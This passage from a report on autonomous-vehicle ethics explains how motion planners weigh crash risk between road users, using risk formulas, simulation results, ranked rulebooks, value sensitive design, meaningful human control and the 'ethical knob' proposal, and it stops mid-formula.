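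Harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. If road users A and B have masses m and speeds v and collide at an angle α, the change for A is:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

When a 1,500 kg car doing 50 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. A second formula turns this into a number between 0 and 1:

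H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, so that H is the probability of at least a serious injury. They used separate constants for people inside vehicles and people without protection. The value of c_area depends on which part of a vehicle is hit.

The danger changes along a path, so the planner uses the highest value of p × H as the path's risk to that person. A long exposure therefore counts no more than a brief one at the same level. The planner also counts road users rather than people, because a car usually can't tell how many passengers another vehicle holds. A full bus counts the same as a car with only a driver, although Krügel and Uhl's participants gave more room to vehicles carrying more people.

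### Five principles as formulas

With n road users, the planner calculates four quantities for each path:

- **Total risk:** J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n
- **Equality:** J_E = the average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of road users
- **Protection of the worst-off:** J_M = (the largest Hᵢ)^γ, with γ at least 1
- **Responsibility:** J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ, with each r at least 0 and below 1

Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral dissertation on the same planner, combines them like this:

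risk cost = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

The last term is a discount. If a cyclist has an r of 0.3, the planner counts only 70% of the cyclist's risk in the total. Keeping r below 1 means that everyone's risk still counts and this term never rewards the planner for endangering someone who has broken a rule.

Three things can raise r. The first is breaking traffic rules. To detect this, the planner works out the area each person could reach while obeying the rules, and a collision outside that area is that person's responsibility. The second is having other options, as the driver behind usually does in a rear-end collision. The third is mass, which gives motor vehicles a small r however well they are driven. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the exact values to future research.

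Unlike Leben's maximin, which compares risks of death, the worst-off term compares only the harm a collision would do if it happened. A severe but very unlikely crash can therefore outweigh a likely one that is only slightly milder.

The equality term can also improve the score when one person's risk rises and nobody's falls. Suppose two people face risks of 0.4 and 0.1. The average is 0.25 and the gap is 0.3, so with equal weights they add up to 0.55. If the car raised the safer person's risk to 0.4, the average would be 0.4 and the gap 0. The sum would fall to 0.40, which counts as an improvement although nobody is better off. Philosophers call this levelling down. Under these formulas, raising the lowest risk lowers the combined score whenever w_E is more than half of w_B, for any number of people, if the worst-off term stays the same. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their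 simulations. The dissertation's weights, 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off, avoid the problem.

Geisslinger defends the mixture by showing that each principle gives bad results on its own. A planner that used only equality, for example, would choose certain and maximum harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) commented on the planner in the same journal, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Critics have objected that some of the principles were taken out of context and can directly oppose one another. The principles are meant to restrain one another, so opposition isn't a fault in itself, but it does mean that the weights decide the disputed cases.

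The fifth principle is the maximum acceptable risk, R_max. The planner chooses only among paths that stay within it. If there are none, it ignores comfort and progress and scores every path on risk alone. Geisslinger tested this with a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a rural road, with lorries coming the other way. Without a limit, the car overtook, because its progress score got worse the longer it stayed behind. With a limit of one in ten million, it stayed behind, although it had no specific rule about overtaking scooters. This limit is the closest that any of these formulas comes to defining how much risk people may impose on one another to get around, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave the number for society to decide.

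### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China, some recorded and some invented to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which did not calculate risk. They left out responsibility because the simulated traffic never reacted to the car. Both planners that calculated risk were safer for everyone than the standard one. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one moved risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, reducing their risk by more than it raised the car's.

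The dissertation repeats the comparison with the weights given above, which came from an online survey of 247 people, and adds planners that follow a single principle. The figures are the harm scores H added up over all the simulated crashes:

| Planner | The car itself | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
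| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Mixture of three principles | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the mixture cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half and raised harm to the car by 6%. It also raised harm to people in other vehicles from 3.16 to 4.23, figures obtained by subtracting the harm to pedestrians and cyclists from the harm to all other road users.

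Adding other principles to total risk achieved very little. The planner that minimised only total risk protected pedestrians and cyclists almost as well as the mixed planner, and did slightly better overall. Most of the benefit seems to come from counting other people's risk at all. The planner that protected only the worst-off did more than three times as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the one that minimised total risk, presumably because it ignored probability. This is a reason to reject that planner's version of the formula, but not the version Leben proposed.

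A limit on acceptable risk made more difference than the mixture did. Adding a limit of 1 in 100,000 to the mixed planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. Making the limit ten times stricter raised total harm to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this increase to the scripted traffic, since slowing down doesn't help when the vehicle behind doesn't react.

There were few crashes, so a handful of them could account for the smaller differences in the table. The researchers' university, the Technical University of Munich, announced plans to test the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

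### Training a network on the same costs

Geisslinger's planner compares explicit paths, so an engineer can look up why one beat another. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, put nearly the same formulas into reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Their program, EthicAR, chooses a target speed and a position in the road, and conventional software steers towards them. It earns rewards for making progress, and training pushes it to keep a separate ethical cost below a fixed limit:

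maximise expected reward, subject to expected ethical cost ≤ η

The ethical cost is a weighted sum of terms for total risk, equality and protection of the worst-off. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary driving, so during training the program replayed them more often than uneventful ones. Li and Okhrin trained it on 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo's cars in six American cities and tested it on 75 others.

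A standard version with no ethical cost had an average risk of 0.082 to the car and 0.398 to others. The versions with a cost limit did much better:

| Limit η | Selfish: risk to car | Selfish: risk to others | Ethical: risk to car | Ethical: risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 | 0.031 | 0.099 |

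In one test, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with a traffic jam in the opposite lane. The standard version tried to squeeze past, while EthicAR stayed behind. In another test, two cars were turning left across each other's paths. The standard version came within 0.4 seconds of a collision, and EthicAR kept the risk lowest throughout.

Li and Okhrin conclude that considering others also protects the car, because the ethical version was safer for its own occupants than the selfish one at two of the three limits. That would weaken the social dilemma of 2015, but a program that tried only to protect the car should in principle have found any path that protected it better. The limits may explain why it didn't. The selfish and ethical costs add up different things, so a limit of 0.6 on one need not be as strict as a limit of 0.6 on the other. The results also varied widely between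 scenarios, with a standard deviation of 0.074 around the best average of 0.071. Even a good formula is of little use if the program fails to learn it. When Li and Okhrin removed the extra replay of dangerous moments, the ethical version at the strictest limit was slightly worse for others than the selfish one (0.165 against 0.154).

Even the standard version's reward function contains moral weights. It deducts 10 points for hitting a vehicle, and 15 for either hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or driving off the road. A program trained only on these penalties would not learn to drive onto an empty verge rather than hit a cyclist.

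### Risk from the other person's side

An automated car that moves out of a driver's blind spot and cuts in front may have detected that it has enough room. The other driver doesn't know this, and may brake or swerve. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that planning software usually gets such cases wrong because it estimates all risk from the car's point of view. They write that risk can differ between the two sides because a crash may injure one party more, and because one party may be less able to predict what the other will do.

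Their planner therefore makes two estimates for each encounter: the risk to the car, given what the car knows about the other road user, and the risk to the other road user, given what that person can probably tell about the car. It can then minimise one of three costs:

- **Egoistic:** J_e = the average of the car's own risks
- **Altruistic:** J_a = the average of the other road users' risks
- **Collective:** J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2

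The collective cost is essentially the total-risk principle with both sides' estimates included. It gives no extra priority to the worst-off.

The researchers simulated 683 scenarios: 547 at a T-junction, 71 where lanes merged and 65 recorded on an American highway. They ran each one seven times, once with the egoistic planner and three times each with the collective and altruistic planners, assuming in turn that other road users found the car easy, moderately hard or hard to predict. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for the car and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the worst overall result, because it exposed the car to a lot of danger without consistently protecting others much better.

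In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car stopped and let it pass. In one merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its behaviour well, and otherwise slowed down and took a larger gap further back. It lost hardly any distance by driving considerately. At the T-junction, both cars covered about 52 metres on average.

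These percentages measure estimated risk rather than injuries, so a planner built to reduce other people's estimated risk will score well. The size of the trade-off is more interesting, but it depends on how predictable the car was to others. The researchers set that predictability by hand because, they say, models of it are in their infancy. They also say that Geisslinger and colleagues' planner ignores asymmetries in both prediction and injury. They are right about prediction, but the planner does account for unequal injury, since the formula for Δv gives very different figures for the pedestrian and the car.

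What counts as a risk to someone is also a moral question. A cyclist who can't see a car coming is in more danger because they can't get out of its way. A nervous driver beside a car that is certain to stay in its lane is uncomfortable but not in danger. Both may deserve consideration, but a planner that doesn't distinguish danger from discomfort could make one person less safe to spare another some discomfort.

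### Age in the harm estimate

Including age could make a harm model more accurate, because older people are more fragile. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left out age and sex, in line with ethics committees and the law in many countries. Their model does include other kinds of vulnerability, giving a pedestrian a higher H than a driver for the same change in speed.

Leaving age out has consequences of its own. Suppose that one path has a 10% chance of hitting an 80-year-old and another has a 12% chance of hitting a 30-year-old. The harm figures are invented:

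| | Path towards the 80-year-old | Path towards the 30-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if H is 0.4 for everyone | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| Risk if H is 0.6 for the older person and 0.3 for the younger | 0.060 | 0.036 |

If the second row is closer to the truth, the car that ignores age takes the path with the higher chance of serious injury, and the older person bears that risk. Lawyers would call this possible indirect discrimination, in which a rule applies equally to everyone but leaves one group worse off. A car that uses age discriminates directly, because it exposes the younger person to risk on the basis of a characteristic they can't change.

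The best argument for including age is that it only helps estimate how likely an injury is, and every injury still counts the same. But the same reasoning applies to sex, disability and body size, which can also affect injuries. The car would then have to sort pedestrians by all of these traits from a camera image, and people it misjudged would lose protection.

How the car uses the estimate seems to matter more than whether it has one. Slowing down for an older person on an otherwise empty crossing is hard to object to, because it delays the passenger by a few seconds and endangers nobody else. Steering towards a younger person instead needs a much stronger justification. A developer could also use the older person's figure for every pedestrian, so that the car doesn't have to judge anyone's age. The car would then be more careful around all of them, although in the example it would still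 take the path towards the 80-year-old, at 0.060 against 0.072.

### Ranked rules

All of these planners add up different kinds of harm and benefit, so a large enough gain in comfort or progress can in principle outweigh an injury. A "rulebook" prevents this by ranking the rules. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea for the cars of nuTonomy, which belonged to the car-parts maker Aptiv. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that the rules may come from traffic law, local culture or what customers expect. Typical rules are to stay in lane and to keep clear of pedestrians.

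Each rule in a rulebook gives a path a number for how badly the path breaks it. The number could be the seconds spent above the limit for a speed rule, or the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies for a rule against harm. In a fully ranked rulebook, the planner compares paths on the highest rule first and looks at the next rule only if they tie. A car will cross a double white line to avoid hitting something, because the rule against collisions ranks higher. Designers can also leave two rules unranked, or give them equal rank and combine them in a weighted sum.

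The order in which rules are ranked can matter as much as any weight. If keeping clear of obstacles ranks above staying in lane, a car crosses the line to pass a stationary vehicle; if the order is reversed, it squeezes past within its lane. Censi and colleagues also simulated a car doing 34 km/h when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both coming slowly towards it. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and the impact was gentler. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane, where the impact was harder. Under a strict ranking, it would stay in its lane however much harder the impact was.

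With weights, the designer can set a limit to such exchanges. In the example of the cyclist and the lorry in this report's first table, staying behind the cyclist (path C) instead of passing (path B) prevented four serious injuries per billion manoeuvres but added ten seconds to each manoeuvre. That comes to 2.5 billion seconds, or about 79 years of waiting, per injury prevented. A weighted planner waits only if an injury counts for more than that. A planner that ranks safety above progress always waits, even to prevent one injury in a trillion manoeuvres, so it would have trouble driving at all. In practice its designers would have to set a threshold below which risks don't count as breaking the safety rule, and that threshold would serve the same purpose as a weight.

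Rankings are easier for outsiders to understand and debate. NuTonomy's software had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen groups, including a rule against scaring farm animals. They think the public, not engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability through national or global regulation. But a rulebook that only puts human safety at the top doesn't help when every path endangers a different person, because the conflict is then within the top rule, between one person's safety and another's.

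### The weight that changes the choice

The emergency with the pedestrian, the cyclist and the wall is a conflict of this kind. Harm minimisation chose the cycle lane (total risk 0.40, highest individual risk 0.38) and maximin the wall (0.45 and 0.30). A designer who finds both principles plausible might combine them:

score = w × total risk + (1 − w) × worst risk

The wall then scores 0.30 + 0.15w, the cycle lane 0.38 + 0.02w and braking 0.50 + 0.01w. The lowest score wins:

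| w | Brake in lane | Cycle lane | Wall | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.380 | 0.300 | Wall |
| 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.390 | 0.375 | Wall |
| 0.60 | 0.506 | 0.392 | 0.390 | Wall |
| 0.65 | 0.507 | 0.393 | 0.398 | Cycle lane |
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.400 | 0.450 | Cycle lane |

The wall and the cycle lane score equally when 0.08 = 0.13w, so the choice changes at a w of about 0.62. The passenger bears most of the danger when w is below that value, and the cyclist does when it is above. The software contains no moral reason to choose 0.60 over 0.65, and neither principle can determine the number, since each on its own would set w to 1 or 0.

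The tipping point also depends on the risk estimates. If the passenger's risk at the wall were 0.29 instead of 0.30, the choice would flip at 0.69, and if it were 0.31, the choice would flip at 0.54. Errors of that size are unavoidable, so a designer who carefully chose 0.6 would not really control which way the car went.

The seemingly technical decision whether to sum or average risk has a similar effect. Geisslinger and colleagues divide the total risk by the number of road users so that crowded scenes don't get higher scores just for being crowded. If the designer does the same here, dividing by three, the choice flips at a w of about 0.83 instead of 0.62. At w = 0.7, a planner that uses the sum therefore steers into the cycle lane, and one that uses the average steers towards the wall.

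## How do design methods choose the values a car serves?

A designer who picks a weight of 0.6 rather than 0.65 makes a moral decision late in a project, often without anyone outside the team knowing. Design methods are meant to move such decisions earlier, before anyone writes a cost function or a rule for crashes.

The best-known method is value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and other American researchers developed from the 1990s. It combines three kinds of investigation, which *Understanding Driver Agency in RideSharing* (2024) calls conceptual, empirical and technical. In the conceptual part, the team lists the people who use the technology (direct stakeholders) and the people it affects who don't use it (indirect stakeholders), and asks which values matter to each. A robotaxi's passengers and remote staff are direct stakeholders, while cyclists, residents and a bus driver stuck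 behind the robotaxi are indirect ones. In the empirical part, the team studies how people understand and react to those values, for example through interviews. In the technical part, it checks whether existing technology supports or hinders the values, and starts building technology that supports them better. Teams repeat these investigations several times.

A value such as safety is too vague for an engineer to build from. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) describes the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's "values hierarchy", which has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm is something the product should be able to do, and a requirement is specific enough to test.

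### From pedestrian safety to a speed limit

On a street lined with parked vans, one norm for the safety of pedestrians is that the car should be able to stop for somebody who walks out from behind a van. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, turned this norm into a formula. If the car is Δs metres from the point where the person would step in front of it, its speed v must satisfy:

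v < √(t²a² + 2aΔs) − ta

Here t is the car's reaction time and a is how hard it can brake. With their example values of 1 second and 6.5 m/s², the limit is 39 km/h at 20 metres, 24 km/h at 10 metres and 14 km/h at 5 metres. The limit lapses once the car is so close that it will have passed before the person can get in front of it, which depends on the sideways clearance, d, and the person's speed, u. In a slightly simplified version of the model, the highest steady speed at which the car will always either stop in time or get past first is:

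v = 2a(d/u − t)

| Clearance from the parked van | Limit for a person walking at 1.6 m/s | Limit for a child running at 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | no safe steady speed | no safe steady speed |
| 2 m | 12 km/h | no safe steady speed |
| 3 m | 41 km/h | 4 km/h |
| 4 m | 70 km/h | 21 km/h |

Where there is no safe steady speed, the car must slow almost to a stop as it approaches the gap. An engineer can calculate either column, but "pedestrian safety" does not settle which pedestrian to plan for. Graubohm and colleagues point out that young children can run at 10 km/h, twice the pedestrian speed in the European Union's collision tests.

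They also simulated a narrow street where the car had to pass three parked motorhomes with 32.5 centimetres to spare. The trip took 16.8 seconds without the formula. With the example values, including a walking pedestrian, it took 29.1 seconds, and the car slowed to below walking pace at each motorhome. When they assumed a sprinting pedestrian, black ice and slow reactions, it took 76 seconds. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that developers should not choose these assumptions alone. The public could accept that some such accidents will still happen, or cities could change the street so that nobody can step out unseen right beside moving traffic.

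*Automated Driving Safety* derives a minimum distance from pedestrians from an acceptable level of risk, which it bases on accident statistics. This makes the decision explicit, but somebody still has to judge that a risk is acceptable because people already live with a similar one.

### A controller for a hidden crossing

Graubohm and colleagues started from a norm and did not consult stakeholders. In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues applied a modified form of the whole method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing that it cannot fully see. They tested the resulting speed controller in a real vehicle on a closed course.

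*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) describes a controller of this kind. It earns 100 points for reaching the end of the route, loses 50 for failing to yield to someone on the crossing, and loses 5 for exceeding 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) when it cannot see whether anyone is crossing. These figures roughly correspond to mobility, legality and safety, three values that Thornton discusses elsewhere.

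In one simulation, a pedestrian stood on the crossing behind a large stationary vehicle. A simpler controller slowed the car in proportion to how much of the scene was hidden, but it sped up again too early, and the car narrowly missed the pedestrian. With Thornton's controller, which slowed the car to about 2 m/s, the pedestrian was safe, but the car got stuck because it was too close to the stationary vehicle to steer around it. Thornton calls this too conservative.

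Finding such failures is part of the method, and Thornton's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), reports a second round of design. But the values still only loosely determine the numbers. Talking to pedestrians can reveal that they want drivers to yield, but it can hardly show that failing to yield should be penalized ten times as heavily as driving too fast past a blocked view.

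### Sixteen people and a crossing

Several of the same researchers wanted to know whether ordinary engineers could use the method. For *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles*, Millar, Paz and colleagues (2020) ran a four-hour workshop at Stanford for 16 people from the industry, most of them engineers. The participants had to decide what a car should do when it is 100 feet from a crossing on a road with a 25 mph limit and a pedestrian at the kerb has a 20% chance of stepping out. By Graubohm and colleagues' example values, a car travelling at that limit could still stop in time if it started braking within about a second.

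After a first attempt without guidance, small groups went through five steps:

1. List everyone the decision affects, ideally at least 20 stakeholders.
2. Choose three to five of them, and write down their goals and values.
3. Describe up to four conflicts, by completing the sentence "[value 1] conflicts with [value 2] because …".
4. Try to resolve one conflict by dissolving it (a footbridge would let both the pedestrian and the car keep moving), by a compromise that partly satisfies both values, or by a trade-off that gives one of them up.
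5. Sketch a solution and present it to the other groups.

The lists of stakeholders were much longer than in the first attempt, and participants said they could use parts of the process at work. But one complained that "there was no logical process to narrow down the stakeholders". Millar and colleagues had deliberately left this open so that groups would not simply pick the obvious people. That is reasonable in a workshop, but in a real project, anyone who is dropped at the second step has no further influence on the car, so the method needs a defensible way of choosing.

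### Tracking and tracing

A team can follow all these steps and still build a car that nobody can properly answer for. Meaningful human control is meant to prevent this. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave it two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must always be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating it, who must be in a position to understand what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

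Neither condition requires someone at the wheel, and having a person approve each decision is not always enough to satisfy them. Suppose a robotaxi stops behind an unloading lorry and sends a remote worker a request to cross the centre line. The worker has a few camera images and six other cars waiting, and approves the request after five seconds. The car pulls out at normal speed and hits an oncoming cyclist hidden by the lorry.

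The cyclist's safety was a strong reason to edge out slowly, whatever the worker had approved, so the car failed the tracking condition. The company's log records the worker's approval, but the worker could not see the cyclist and had no time to look for one. The manager who decided how many cars each worker handles, or the engineer who chose the camera images, may be better placed to answer for the crash. If neither could have understood what their decision would do on the road, the tracing condition fails too, even though a human approved the manoeuvre.

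A company could turn this analysis into requirements, such as a minimum view for the worker, a limit on waiting requests and a safe default when nobody answers. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) lists a driving licence, a two-way communication link and monitoring information among the key requirements for remote control. These let a person intervene but don't guarantee enough time to think. Requests overwhelmed Waymo's remote team during the San Francisco power cut, and the extra requests did not give people more control.

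### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

The tracking condition is of little use to an engineer without a list of the reasons a car should respond to. To draw up such a list, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (July 2025). Twelve were academics and six worked in industry. Seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel. Their fields included motion planning, safety, psychology, ethics and law.

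The experts first described what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, mostly using their own examples of traffic situations. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 categories: obeying the law, behaving in ways other people find fair and courteous, limiting emissions, treating people equally, saving time, winning public acceptance, adapting to local custom, reducing risk, communicating with other road users, providing comfort, monitoring the road constantly, giving a driver enough warning before handing over control, and not relying on that driver to stay alert.

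The experts then watched a video in which a driverless car, taking a passenger to an important meeting, comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Double yellow lines forbid overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty. Experts who predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Others expected the passenger to take control and overtake, which a robotaxi passenger cannot do.

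The questions were about what would happen, but some experts also said what should happen. Only one, the only specialist in the law on driverless cars, thought the car should stay behind. Several thought it should cross the lines. They argued that a slow car frustrates the drivers behind it and may tempt them to take risks, that stop-and-go traffic increases emissions, and that cyclists find it stressful when a car follows them closely. Safety was a reason both for avoiding a risky manoeuvre and for not holding up traffic.

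Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. Obeying the law is the default. But a car may depart from the law in a limited way for values such as comfort, efficiency or the environment, as long as safety is "fully maintained". This condition is hard to apply because driving on the wrong side of the road always adds some risk, and one expert observed that a car required to avoid all risk might never move. The guidelines do not specify how much added risk is acceptable.

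The choice of participants is a more basic problem. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals, and did not recruit anyone as a cyclist or a passenger. A later part of the interview, which they have left for future work, asked the experts to imagine being the cyclist. An expert's guess about what cyclists want is a poor substitute for asking cyclists, and value sensitive design includes empirical work partly to avoid such guesses.

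### Recommendations and standards

The closest thing to an official European statement of this approach is *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by 14 independent experts that the European Commission published, though the Commission does not necessarily share its views. The experts took their principles from the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights, discussed a draft with industry, researchers and policymakers at a workshop, and made 20 recommendations. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine researchers, chaired the group, and Santoni de Sio drafted the report as rapporteur.

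Several of the recommendations are close to norms in van de Poel's sense. No category of road user should be in more danger from driverless cars than from comparable conventional driving. This applies to every new model and software update, not just to the average. Cars may have to give cyclists more room if cyclists now suffer more than their share of harm. Remote operators need enough time, information and training to make responsible decisions. The group did not write a separate rule for crash dilemmas because it thinks acceptable behaviour in a dilemma can emerge from a fair distribution of risk in ordinary driving.

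The group's recommendation about cyclists allows extra protection for one category of people if harm to the others does not rise above its current baseline. In this report's first example, moving over protected the cyclist but raised the passenger's expected injuries from 2 to 5. Under the recommendation, the car may move over if human drivers now injure six passengers in the same number of manoeuvres, but not if they injure four. The test is usable, but its answer depends on how dangerous human driving is.

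Bonnefon and colleagues disagree with the experts in the 2025 study about when a car may break traffic rules. Bonnefon's group accepts that a car may sometimes break a rule for safety, but never for comfort or efficiency. Although both groups draw on ideas of responsible design, they would give an engineer different instructions in the case of the cyclist and the double yellow lines.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) avoids such conflicts by not prescribing answers. Its *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (ISO 39003, 2023) gives guidance on the ethical aspects of autonomous vehicle safety. It covers values, principles and the "maxims" that designers build from them, as well as specific behaviours such as changing lanes, negotiating with other road users and handling unavoidable collisions. It also covers checking a finished system against ethical criteria and reviewing it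 again after software updates.

A company can certify for itself that it has addressed these matters. But ISO sets no requirements for what a car should decide and offers no guidance on methodology, so two companies could both follow the standard and give cyclists very different amounts of room. The standard also applies only to vehicles that can drive themselves anywhere (level 5 on the industry's scale), so it excludes today's robotaxis, which work only in set areas.

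### Whose values, and why those?

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in *What Values in Design?* (2011) that value sensitive design lacks an ethical theory. The method can establish what stakeholders value, but not whether they are right to value it, which is Hume's is-ought problem again. If residents of a wealthy street want robotaxis to use the poorer street next to it, a careful interviewer will record this as a value, but the method can't show whether it is fair.

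Meaningful human control has the same difficulty. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) acknowledges that tracking is "not value neutral". In the case of the double yellow lines, the passenger has a reason to overtake, the cyclist to want plenty of space, and the road authority to keep everyone in lane. A car cannot act on all three reasons. Suryana and colleagues count only reasons that justify an action, not those that only motivate people, a distinction they take from Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022). Under this rule, the car should not obey a passenger merely because the passenger is impatient. But moral theory is still needed to determine which reasons justify overtaking.

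Software can help find conflicts between values. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, turned values into formal requirements that a program can check for contradictions, and tried this on a network of medical sensors. For a car, such a program might flag that "wait until the view is clear" and "never block a bus lane" can't always both be met. People still have to decide which requirement takes priority. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) adds a way for people to report unwanted behaviour once the cars are on the road. These reports would reveal values that the designers had missed, but would favour the people who complain most.

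Defenders have three replies. In the first, Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren accept the criticism and want designers to combine the method with an explicit ethical theory. The European group did something similar by starting from the Charter, under which nobody may sacrifice a person's basic rights for other social goods. This gives designers a reason to overrule the residents of the wealthy street, but the reason comes from the Charter rather than the consultation, and the Charter is too general to determine a following distance.

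Another reply is that many conflicts do not need a ranking, because designers can remove them. If a city removes the parking spaces next to a crossing, the car can see the pedestrian, and nobody has to weigh the safety of a running child against twelve seconds of delay. This is the most attractive feature of the approach, and surveys and theories that begin with a fixed set of outcomes exclude this option. But it depends on the city making the change, and a carmaker has to write software for the street as it is.

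The third reply is that the methods were never supposed to produce verdicts. Millar and colleagues say their framework is meant to expose ethical questions early and contains no formulas for answering them. Exposing the questions early might have mattered in the case of Elaine Herzberg, since a team that had to list 20 stakeholders could well have thought of jaywalkers.

That is only a plausible guess, because there is little evidence that these methods change finished cars. Millar and colleagues relied on what participants said straight after the workshop. They had no comparison group and did not check what participants later built. Thornton and colleagues produced an experimental controller, not a product. Researchers are still working out how to measure meaningful human control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports a lack of methods for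 directly evaluating whether the interaction between drivers and automated systems supports such control. It proposes a method for a driver in a simulator, but the method does not cover remote staff.

American regulators might have collected better evidence. In 2016 they asked companies to describe voluntarily how they had handled conflicts between values, but some manufacturers and engineering bodies replied that it was unclear how to do this, and the regulators dropped the request a year later. A company could test the process directly, and fairly simply, by putting one team through it and not another, then comparing how fast cars running each team's software pass parked vans and how much room they leave.

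## Who should make these decisions?

However a company chooses its weights, somebody needs the authority to approve them. Jason Millar, a Canadian philosopher who later helped run the Stanford workshop for engineers, complained in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014) that people were debating how a car should react in a crash but rarely who should decide.

### Owners and passengers

In Millar's "tunnel problem", a child trips and falls in front of a one-lane tunnel. The car can only hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar thinks the choice belongs to the passenger. A designer who makes it for them is making an end-of-life decision for a stranger, which doctors try not to do. A cancer patient decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying patient whether to have CPR, because such questions have no answer that is right for everybody. In medicine, overriding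 the patient is called paternalism, and Millar thinks a car can be paternalistic by design. For example, a very old passenger might always prefer to die rather than hit a child, and a car designed to protect her regardless would go against her wishes. Millar would require consent only for serious matters, as in medicine.

*The ethics of driverless cars*, from Queen's University, reports that nearly half of respondents to an informal poll on Robohub said the passenger should decide.

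The medical comparison is flawed because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only their own life, while a passenger who tells the car to drive on decides that the child will die. This is an end-of-life decision for the child too, and the child has no say in it. No hospital would let a patient choose a treatment that killed another patient. Millar's argument therefore supports letting passengers take on more risk, as the old woman would, or wait longer behind cyclists, but not letting them reduce their own risk by putting someone else in more danger.

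### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, worked out how such a choice might operate. Their car has a dial that runs from "altruist" through "impartial" to "egoist". The passenger's life gets a weight x between 0 and 1, and the other person's life gets 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the chance of death and takes the path with the lower result. Suppose that x is 0.6, that swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and that staying on course has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian:

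- Swerve: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- Stay on course: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, staying on course would score 0.28 and the car would not swerve, although an impartial car still would.

The same formula shows what the more selfish settings mean. If the pedestrian is certain to die unless the car swerves, the car will hit the pedestrian whenever the passenger's risk from swerving is above (1 − x)/x:

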